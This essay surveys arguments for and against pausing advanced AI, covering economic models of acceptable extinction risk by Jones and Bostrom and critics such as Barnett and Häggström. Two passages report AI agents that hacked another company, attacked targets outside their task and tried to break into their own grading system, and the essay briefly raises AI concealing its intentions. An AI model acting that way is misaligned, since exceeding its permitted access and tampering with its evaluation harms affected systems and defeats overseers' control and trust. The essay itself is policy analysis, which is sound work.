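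In November 2026 four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, asking a San Francisco judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They argue that the companies have broken California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. An order would bind these five American companies but not developers elsewhere. Max More and Yudkowsky had both warned that this kind of partial halt would give the lead to less careful people.

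### Whether a pause would delay cures

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. He wrote that medicine is in the "stone age" compared with what humans and machines could achieve together (Axios, *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*, 2023). He also wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die by preventing a life-saving AI "is a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023).

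More had made a similar charge in 2000, when he called people who held technology back complicit in deaths from aging. Andreessen's version has the same weakness as de Grey's claim that failing to rescue someone is like killing them. By the same reasoning, a company that killed people by releasing an AI too early would be at least as guilty. The day after Andreessen made his charge, a writer in Fortune (2023) asked about the lives that AI might end, and whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow down AI in medicine.

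In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

If Amodei is right, ordinary medical research could make up for very little of a pause. His earlier forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years implies that strong AI would make research about ten times as fast. If research ran at s times its normal speed during a one-year pause, researchers would make s years of ordinary progress. The same progress would take s/10 years with strong AI, so the pause would delay a cure by 1 − s/10 years.

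| Speed of medical research during the pause | Delay to a cure from a one-year pause |
|---|---|
| Normal | About 11 months |
| Twice normal | About 10 months |
| Five times normal | 6 months |

The common reply is that doctors and biologists could have kept using existing AI during a pause. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not cover all AI research or systems already on the market. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a pause would take working tools away from patients. But the table shows that it answers Amodei's forecast only if existing systems already make research several times as fast.

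Matthew Barnett, a researcher who favours faster AI development, expected general-purpose AI agents to improve health much more than specialised tools would. In a comment under *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026), he was responding to a suggestion that people could speed up programs like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down language models. He argued that medicine depends on the rest of the economy. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, he wrote, because they also required an industry that could liquefy helium on a large scale. He concluded that the most useful systems are also the risky ones.

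This is a serious objection to Katja Grace's selective halt. However, an agent that can run a factory or a clinical trial need not be a superintelligence, so the 2025 proposal to prohibit superintelligence might give up much less of the benefit than a ban on general-purpose AI would. The lawsuit could give up more, because a ban on new models, taken literally, would include medical ones. However, Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) describes the target as advanced systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks.

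Six months was also short compared with what was at stake. By the break-even calculation for people now alive, a pause that delayed every cure by the full six months would still have been worthwhile if it had lowered the risk of extinction by a little under 0.4 percentage points.

### Whether a pause would become permanent

A pause might last much longer than its supporters intended. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023) put the chance at 10 to 50 percent that legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Barnett was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm, but he thought it could easily be extended. Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident was supposed to last three months, but it became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants.

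Barnett acknowledges that other pauses have ended quickly, and mentions the voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms. That moratorium seems to be the closest precedent for the 2023 letter, because the scientists themselves asked for time to work out safety rules and resumed their experiments once they had the rules.

Barnett gave two reasons why an AI pause would be harder to end. First, an AI might conceal its intentions, and nobody knows how to prove that it isn't. He doubted that companies required to prove their systems safe could do so within decades. Second, computers would keep improving during the pause, so companies could train much more capable models as soon as it ended. Governments that foresaw this might prefer to extend the pause.

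Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* argues that regulation usually prevents harm but also blocks much that is good, and that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept companies from building new nuclear plants for decades. Regulators have little reason to lift a ban if they are blamed for accidents but not for the benefits people miss.

These arguments apply more strongly to the 2025 statement than to the 2023 letter. The letter named a minimum length for the pause, but the statement sets no end date, and a few prominent sceptics might be enough to prevent the broad scientific consensus it requires. Barnett correctly predicted in 2023 that people would ask for stricter limits as AI improved. But governments have not imposed even a six-month pause, so his prediction about how long a pause would last remains untested.

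Barnett also thought that only a world government with intrusive surveillance could maintain a pause for more than a few decades. As training became cheaper, any country could break the agreement and grow rich, much as tax havens profit by undercutting other countries. A commenter called Zach objected that countries would sooner abandon a pause than accept totalitarian rule. Barnett replied that about 26 percent of the world's people already live in closed autocracies. That makes another autocracy easy to imagine, but dozens of rival autocracies are far from a single world government, so Zach seems right that the pause would probably collapse first.

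Barnett did not find it particularly plausible that humanity would never build advanced AI, so his estimate of 10 to 50 percent is not the chance of losing the whole long-term future. But for a 70-year-old who hopes for a cure for aging, a 20-year pause may be as bad as a permanent one.

### Whether a pause would lower the risk

Barnett's main belief is that a pause would not make AI safer, and if he is right, the other arguments matter much less. In January 2026 he wrote that AI was very unlikely to cause human extinction and that delay would not meaningfully reduce the risk. Aeroplanes, elevators and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely and found and corrected their faults. He thought AI was improving in the same way.

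Barnett would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. Both cases are clear, since the break-even reduction is about 0.75 points for a one-year delay and 7.5 for a ten-year delay. He wrote that nearly a billion people would die during a ten-year delay, but at today's rate the total would be about 620 million. A one-year delay that lowered the risk by one point would be a harder test of his view, because that reduction is only slightly above the break-even figure.

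The commenter titotal agreed that people adapt to a technology by using it, but pointed out that this is harder when the technology changes very quickly. If experience makes AI safe, people need enough time with each generation of models to learn from it. This is a reason against both stopping completely and going faster.

Barnett saw no evidence that current models' good behaviour was deceptive. That July, agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Amodei, they attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that was grading them. Their behaviour weakens the claim that ordinary training produces reliable AI, though it doesn't show that they had a long-term hidden plan.

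Amodei thinks slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 but makes sense now. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He was also alarmed that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He still doesn't want a halt. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then try to reach a global agreement.

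Amodei's objection to the 2023 letter was that nobody could say what to do with the extra time. But the signatories had proposed using it for shared safety rules, independent audits and new regulators. None of these required more powerful models, and Amodei's own outside evaluators would do some of the auditing the letter described. He may be right that technical research would have gained little from six months in 2023, but governments and companies might have gained more.

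The computer scientist Scott Aaronson declined to sign the pause letter because he was uncertain. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he wrote that he could imagine a new model leading to everyone's death, but could equally imagine one saving the world from human stupidity, and he did not see why the first was so much likelier. However, the bad outcome need not be likelier to justify a short pause. A six-month delay would only postpone the good outcome, so it could be worthwhile if it had even a small chance of preventing the bad one. A critic of the pause therefore also needs Barnett's claim that delay would prevent very little.

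### The accelerationists

Some people wanted faster AI for reasons other than helping patients. The pseudonymous Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the ideas behind effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, eight months before the pause letter. They started from a theory in physics that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture and use up more energy. They inferred that the universe favours larger and more intelligent civilisations, and that people should help this process along by following the "will of the universe".

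They regarded capitalism as a form of intelligence that constantly moves resources to where they are most useful. Regulators, they thought, have far too simple a picture of the economy to steer it, and suppress the variety it needs to adapt. They also wrote that e/acc, unlike transhumanism, had no particular loyalty to biological life, and that intelligence would have to move into machines to reach the stars.

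A reader of the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* replied with a story about a doctor who can treat a woman's cancer but refuses, on the grounds that the universe wants to recycle the nutrients in her body. The objection is good because a physical tendency can lead to things that nobody should want. If the universe favours intelligence as strongly as Beff Jezos and bayeslord believe, a pause of a few years should hardly trouble them.

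*E/acc rising*, by Santiago Cortés, quotes an e/acc manifesto as saying that the engine of technology and capitalism "cannot be stopped". Vinge and Moravec had said much the same about machine intelligence thirty years earlier.

### Comparison with the Extropians

| Speaker | What delay would lose | Main doubt about a halt | Danger from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| More, 2000 | Lives and the growth of knowledge | Hostile people would carry on | Serious |
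| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Protection from nanotechnology, and a Friendly AI's help | Careless developers would take the lead | Serious |
| Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022 | Growth of intelligence | Central control works badly | Not a reason to slow down |
| Andreessen, 2023 | Lives that AI could save | Markets do better than central control | Dismisses extinction |
| Barnett, 2023–2026 | Lives and prosperity of people now alive | Countries would defect unless a police state stopped them | Extinction very unlikely |
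| Amodei, 2026 | Cures and abundance | Authoritarian powers would build AI | Serious |

Most of the arguments are old. Andreessen, Barnett and Amodei repeat More's appeal on behalf of the dying, and everyone except Amodei shares his distrust of central control. Barnett's belief that technologies become safe through use is close to More's "learning by acting". The accelerationists' idea of machines as humanity's heirs resembles Moravec's.

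Barnett also uses the idea of machine heirs, but to assess how much would be lost in human extinction. If AI killed everyone, he argues, it would probably build its own civilisation and settle space, so the loss would be eight billion lives and not the vast future that Bostrom described in *Astronomical Waste*. Barnett would still regard this as an absolute disaster, whereas Moravec denied that it would be a demise at all. A commenter, Charlie Guthmann, objected that people can care about what happens after their deaths, and that machines might fill the universe with suffering. Barnett had already responded to such worries by asking for evidence that a delay would have a lasting effect on the far future. That is a lot to ask, but a pause that let people build an AI with better values might have such an effect.

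These opponents of a halt differ most in how much they fear AI. Yudkowsky's opposition in 2001 was puzzling because he thought AI might kill everyone. Barnett's is unsurprising, since he wants the benefits and thinks the danger is small. Andreessen does not expect a catastrophe, so he has no reason to give up a cure to prevent one.

Amodei is much more like the Yudkowsky of 2001. According to Swenson, he gave a 1 in 4 chance in 2025 that the future with AI would go "really, really badly", though this could include disasters short of extinction. He continued to build AI, partly for its benefits and partly because he expected that authoritarian governments would otherwise build it. He has since moved towards slowing down, which he attributes to new evidence of danger.

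### Commercial interests

The Extropians had little money at stake in AI, but several people who now oppose a halt have a great deal. Andreessen's firm would lose money if governments slowed the industry. In January 2026, it reposted Horowitz and Andreessen's (2023) podcast about Andreessen's manifesto. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* describes both effective accelerationism and effective altruism as a thin philosophical veneer on Silicon Valley's usual impulses.

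A company can also profit from a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that when Amodei called for slower progress, Anthropic was beating OpenAI, preparing to go public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Limits on every company could protect that lead. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter (Fortune, 2023) but announced his own AI company that July, then welcomed Amodei's proposal in 2026.

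Commercial interest could therefore explain both Andreessen's opposition to any slowdown and Amodei's support for a coordinated one without a halt. An explanation that fits such different positions is not very informative about either man. It helps to know what someone thought before they had money at stake. Barnett was already arguing against a long pause in 2023, before he cofounded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work, so the company can't be the source of his view. Andreessen was an investor long before he wrote his manifesto, so his view can't be checked in the same way.

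Amodei promised to let outside evaluators into Anthropic even if other companies did not, which is some evidence that he is sincere. But he has not asked for a halt, which would cost his company far more.

### Consent and public opinion

The 2023 letter said that decisions about replacing humans must not be left to "unelected tech leaders". In 2025 the Future of Life Institute complained again that companies were pursuing superintelligence without "broad public consent". This is a different kind of reply to the argument from daily deaths because it rests on consent. A surgeon needs a patient's permission for a risky operation, however good the odds. Similarly, even if going ahead with AI would save more lives on average, developers would be gambling with the lives of people who had never agreed to it.

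People who would die during a pause have not consented to that either. A patient with an incurable cancer might accept a risk that a healthy thirty-year-old would refuse, but they can't each have their own policy on superintelligence. A public decision is probably as close to consent as anyone can get, so the 2025 signatories had good reason to make public support a condition of lifting the ban.

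In the discussion of *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), a commenter quoted a public opinion survey in which only 5 percent of respondents supported the present course of fast, unregulated development, and 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe. A headline on Public Citizen's website, "Huge Majorities Want AI Stopped Immediately", goes much further. Someone can want proof of safety before superhuman AI arrives and still be happy for companies to improve the systems they have.

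The survey figures also don't measure how much people would give up for safety. Respondents might be less willing to wait if they were told that AI would probably cure their parents' dementia, with a 1 percent risk of extinction, and more willing if they were told Amodei's figure of 1 in 4. Most people have never had to choose between such benefits and safety, and Andreessen and the signatories of the open letters each mention mainly the side that favours their position.

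## Models of how much extinction risk to accept to avoid delay

The economist Charles Jones and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have each tried to calculate how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for the benefits of advanced AI. Jones started from income and Bostrom from lifespan, which explains much of the difference between their answers.

### Jones on growth and extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), which the journal *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, imagines an AI that makes everyone 10 percent richer each year but might kill everyone. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as

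δ × v ≤ g

Here g is the yearly growth in income, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of spending. American policymakers value the life of a typical 40-year-old at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each remaining year. The average American spends about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6.

If the AI carries a 2 percent risk each year, the expected loss is 2 × 6, or 12 percent of a year's spending. That is more than the 10 percent gain, so people should stop using the AI immediately. At a 1 percent risk, the loss is only 6 percent, so they should continue. But v rises from 6 as they get richer, because they have more to lose by dying, and they should stop when it reaches 10. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration.

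How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, doubling someone's income halves the benefit of another dollar, and people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, doubling income cuts that benefit to a quarter, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a total risk of 4 percent.

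In a second version, people face the whole risk at once and enjoy the benefits if they survive. The table gives the highest risk that Jones found worth taking. Without AI, incomes grow by 2 percent a year and people live 100 years on average.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited income immediately | 10% growth and lifespans of 200 years | Unlimited income and lifespans of 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
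| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Unlimited income adds little when γ is 2 or more, because wellbeing then has a ceiling. In Jones's figures, when γ is 2, present American wellbeing is 6 and the ceiling is 7. Risking a life worth 6 for one worth 7 makes sense only if the chance of dying is below one in seven, or about 14 percent. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7 percent.

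The value of longer life has no such ceiling in this model, since a second century of life is worth as much as the first, apart from discounting. Jones says longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units" because both change life expectancy. At his discount rate, doubling lifespans would justify a 25 percent risk even if nobody became any richer. In the model, the hope of defeating aging is therefore a much better reason to accept the risk from AI than the hope of abundance.

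Jones also found that caring more about the distant future lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI only makes people richer, because extinction would destroy a long future that was going to be good anyway. If AI also doubles lifespans, caring more about the distant future raises the acceptable risk, which can exceed 90 percent. He explains this with a world in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the population forever, so a utilitarian would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction to achieve it.

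This is compatible with Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* because Jones was comparing AI with a future that never has it. If people could get the same long lives after waiting fifty years for a safer AI, a utilitarian who cared about the distant future would wait. Jones acknowledged that it may be best to delay until nobody can lower the risk any further. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to include pauses, and after correcting a programming error in 2025 found that some pauses were worthwhile.

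Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He notes that many people would disagree, and that their view would lead to lower cutoffs.

The same value of life can justify a lot of spending on safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculated that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. He compared this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of national income to address a risk of death of about 0.3 percent.

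### Bostrom's 97 percent

Bostrom began his 2026 paper with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He counted only people now alive. The average person is a little over 30 and life expectancy at birth is about 73, so he rounded the average remaining lifespan to 40 years. He assumed that if superintelligence cured aging, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, a person would live another 1,400 years on average.

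Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching gives people more years on average if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or x < 1 − 40/1,400, which is about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent. If it also made each year twice as good, the limit would rise to 67 percent.

When a reader took the 97 percent to be a level of risk that Bostrom considered acceptable, Bostrom replied that this would be highly misleading. The figure is only the level of risk at which launching stops increasing average life expectancy. It leaves out how people feel about gambling with the years they already have, who would gain or lose, and the option of waiting. The last omission matters most here, since hardly anyone who wants a halt to AI, not even MIRI's leaders, wants humanity to go without superintelligence forever.

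### When a pause pays

Bostrom asked how long people should wait to launch AI if safety research lowers the risk by a constant fraction each year. Average remaining life is then the years people live before the AI is launched, plus 1,400 years multiplied by the share of people still alive at launch and by the chance that the launch goes well.

Suppose the risk today is 20 percent. The table compares launching now with waiting a year, first if research in that year halves the risk to 10 percent, and then if it lowers the risk by only a hundredth, to 19.8 percent.

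| | Launch now | Wait a year, risk halves | Wait a year, risk falls by a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at launch | 20% | 10% | 19.8% |
| Share of people still alive at launch | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Average remaining life | 1,120 years | 1,230 years | 1,096 years |

In the first case, the pause adds 110 years to the average life. The best delay is about 2.6 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 3.4 percent. In the second case, the pause shortens the average life by 24 years, so the best choice is to launch immediately.

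Safety research favours a short delay if it is very fast, because it soon makes the launch safe, or very slow, because people gain little by waiting. Delays are long in between, when the risk is high and falling gradually. Someone who starts from a 99 percent risk should wait about 16 years if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, and about 36 years if it falls by 1 percent. Yudkowsky, who is about that pessimistic, thought in 2023 that learning to build a safe superintelligence might take thirty years, so he could accept much of this calculation and still want a long halt.

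Bostrom's simplified death rate overstates how many people would die during a short pause. He spreads deaths evenly over the 40 remaining years, so 2.5 percent of people, or about 205 million, die in each year of waiting. The real figure is about 62 million a year, because so many people now alive are young. At his rate, a one-year pause must lower a 20 percent risk by about two percentage points to be worthwhile, but at the real rate a little over half a point is enough. If a year of research lowered the risk from 20 to 19 percent, his model would therefore favour an immediate launch, even though waiting would be better at the real death rate.

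### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

Bostrom then made the model more realistic in several steps. Each column of this table keeps the changes made in the columns before it.

| Risk today and yearly reduction | Counting years of life only | With 3% discounting | Life after launch twice as good | Diminishing returns to extra years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, falling by a tenth | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
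| 20%, falling by a tenth | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Launch now | Wait 1.1 years |
| 50%, falling by a tenth | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 6.7 years | Wait 8.4 years |
| 80%, falling by a hundredth | Wait 14.3 years | Wait 75.8 years | Wait 27.1 years | Wait 31.7 years |

Discounting favours waiting because most of the benefit would come centuries from now, while the danger is immediate. At a fairly ordinary discount rate of 3 percent a year, 1,400 years of expected life are worth about 33 years today, and an ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. In the simple choice between building advanced AI now and never building it, the highest acceptable extinction risk therefore falls from 97 percent, Bostrom's best-known number, to about 44 percent.

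If life after the launch would also be twice as good, people have more to gain by getting there, and the limit rises again to about 72 percent. Once the gain is very large, further improvement hardly matters, because people mainly want the best chance of reaching that life, and a safer launch helps with that as much as an early one.

The last column allows for the possibility that an extra ten years matter less to someone who already expects a thousand. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Bostrom used a figure from health economics that implies a person would take the bet only if the chance of doubling their life was at least about 60 percent. This adjustment is mild and, without discounting, would lower his 97 percent only to about 93. Neither Bostrom nor Jones put a ceiling on the value of extra years, and Jones's cautious results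 come from a ceiling on the value of money.

### Priority to the worse off

People's interests also conflict in ways that Bostrom's averages don't show. An 85-year-old with heart failure will probably die during a ten-year pause, while a healthy 20-year-old will probably survive it and then face a safer launch of superintelligence. People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose if the launch goes wrong. Many philosophers think helping the worst off should count for more, and Bostrom concludes that anyone who agrees should want superintelligence sooner.

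Bostrom considers an objection that would reverse this. If a person has had a full life by about seventy, the old lose little by dying before the launch, while the young could lose most of their lives in a failed one. On this view, society should wait considerably longer. Bostrom rejects it because he thinks people undervalue extra years in old age only when they expect to spend them in poor health. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

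The study is good evidence that old people want to live, but not that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to do so. Bostrom discusses old people's concern for their grandchildren, but he thinks it roughly cancels out because young people also want their parents and grandparents to live.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

So far the model assumes that AGI is ready to launch and that safety research advances at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks researchers will learn much faster once they have a finished system to study. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as they run out of easier problems. Waiting a month once the system is finished would therefore improve safety more than waiting a month now.

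In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months to a few years after AGI becomes possible. It can also be worth hurrying to reach that point. In one scenario, where AGI would otherwise take five years, the best launch date can be as early as 1.3 years from now. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that if researchers can test the finished system, they should adjust the length of the pause as results come in rather than fix it in advance, launching sooner if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing.

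The burst of safety progress is an assumption, although a reasonable one. Amodei similarly argues that researchers can learn much more from today's models than from those of 2023. But the plan also requires people to keep a finished AGI under control while they study it. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, so control is far from guaranteed. Hurrying also leaves people fewer years to prepare.

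Competition may leave too little time to slow down in the final stages. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he puts the present lead at a few months, which is shorter than many of the pauses he calculated. He allows that the United States and China might both suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

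Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. People who pause too early may decide the pause was pointless and refuse to try another when it would help. An exemption for national security could move the work from companies to armies. Like Barnett, he worries about a sudden jump in AI when the pause ends.

He also describes how a temporary pause could go on forever without anyone intending it. A swimmer at the edge of cold water may keep deciding to go in a minute later. In the same way, if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may prefer to wait, and their successors will have the same reason to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless a single country or international body controlled the timing.

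These objections are about feasibility and don't follow from Bostrom's calculations. He says he analysed the timing as if someone could simply turn a knob to the right date, and that the results do not by themselves support any particular policy. In his slogan he goes a little further and tells people to move quickly now.

### The people left out

Leaving out future generations greatly raises the extinction risk worth accepting. Suppose the risk from launching AI is 50 percent today and each year falls by a twentieth of its current level. If people count only their own years of life, they should launch after about 9 years, when the risk is still 32 percent, and they can then expect to live another 774 years on average. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, they could wait about 22 years instead, which would halve the risk to 16 percent.

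Bostrom replied to critics that he thinks this view may be one part of a reasonable moral outlook, but that he was not defending it as correct or as his own all-things-considered view. He said it helps to study a complicated subject one part at a time. He added that governments do much more for their present citizens than for people who might live in millions of years. This is true, but a politician who learned that everyone would become infertile tomorrow would presumably regard it as a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive would be fine.

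Häggström, who cares about future generations himself, objects that present people care about more than how long and how well they live. Many want humanity to continue after they die, or want to live in a world they understand. A person-affecting view could count those wishes, since they belong to people who exist, but Bostrom's model does not. Häggström thinks most ordinary people, if asked, would not accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000.

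Most people might answer differently if they were seriously ill, and nobody seems to have asked them carefully. But Häggström is probably right that Bostrom's assumptions are closer to a committed transhumanist's wishes than to most people's.

Häggström's main moral objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent, an omission he calls "shockingly elitist". He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, but does not require unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. The objection also weakens Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with surgery, because the people who would bear the risk have not been asked for their consent.

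A reader made the same point by replacing the risk with certain deaths. Bostrom says in a footnote that his risk figure can also stand for the share of humanity that dies at the launch. A 97 percent limit would then allow someone to kill 97 percent of people so that the remaining 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. That would be monstrous, but arguably better than a 97 percent chance of extinction, since the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not, even if the numbers are identical. He also said some people object to very unequal results even when everyone had the same chance.

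His reply gives a good reason to reject the massacre. It offers less support to someone who launches a superintelligence they believe will probably kill everyone, because launching it is also an action and not merely a failure to stop progress.

### How people might use the paper

Häggström regards Bostrom's statement that he is taking only the perspective of existing people as a "deniability clause". It lets Bostrom answer objections by saying that his conclusions merely follow from that perspective, while other people cite them as a reason to hurry. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and postpone the one that includes future people. He finds the idea of policymakers reading the published analysis a nightmare.

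His account of the paper is a little unfair. He writes that it sometimes favours an immediate launch at a 95 percent risk, but in the timing model this happens only if safety research makes no progress. If the risk fell by half each year, the best delay would be almost five years. He also calls Bostrom's position accelerationism, although a pause of several years before launching AGI would be far more than any company has promised.

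The concern about how people will use the paper is still reasonable, because someone who wanted a respectable argument for speed could easily find a sentence to quote. Bostrom states the limits of his method near the beginning and again in his conclusions, but some of his most quotable sentences leave them out. In one, he writes that "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence is surgery for a fatal condition. In the copy on his website, he says it "becomes clear" that people would live longer if superintelligence came reasonably soon, while in the version he posted online for discussion, he says only that this "becomes plausible".

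Häggström particularly feared that the paper would encourage Amodei to press ahead. Amodei has since asked for slower progress, so the paper, if he read it, did not have that effect.

### Whether Bostrom changed his view

Bostrom raised the idea that existing people have a reason to hurry in *Astronomical Waste* in 2003, and repeated it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of the book, he wrote that the person-affecting perspective favours speed, because people now alive are likely to die within a century and advanced technology might save them. From the impersonal perspective, he thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad, because it would bring machine intelligence sooner and with less understanding.

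The summary adds a qualification that anticipates part of the 2026 model. Once people already alive have a reasonable chance of very long lives, they have much more to lose in a catastrophe, so they should become more careful about trading safety for speed.

Bostrom mainly changed the question he was asking. In 2003 he answered it for both moral views but focused mostly on the impersonal one. He ended *Superintelligence* by calling the reduction of existential risk our principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". In 2026 he answered only for people now alive, and said that a matching paper on the impersonal view might never be written. The new calculations don't contradict his earlier advice that people who value the distant future should put safety first.

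His emphasis has changed a great deal, though, and he may also give more weight to existing people than he used to. He now worries that humanity might never build superintelligence, which is a reason for speed on the impersonal view as well. But in 2002 he already listed a permanent halt to technological progress among the possible existential catastrophes.
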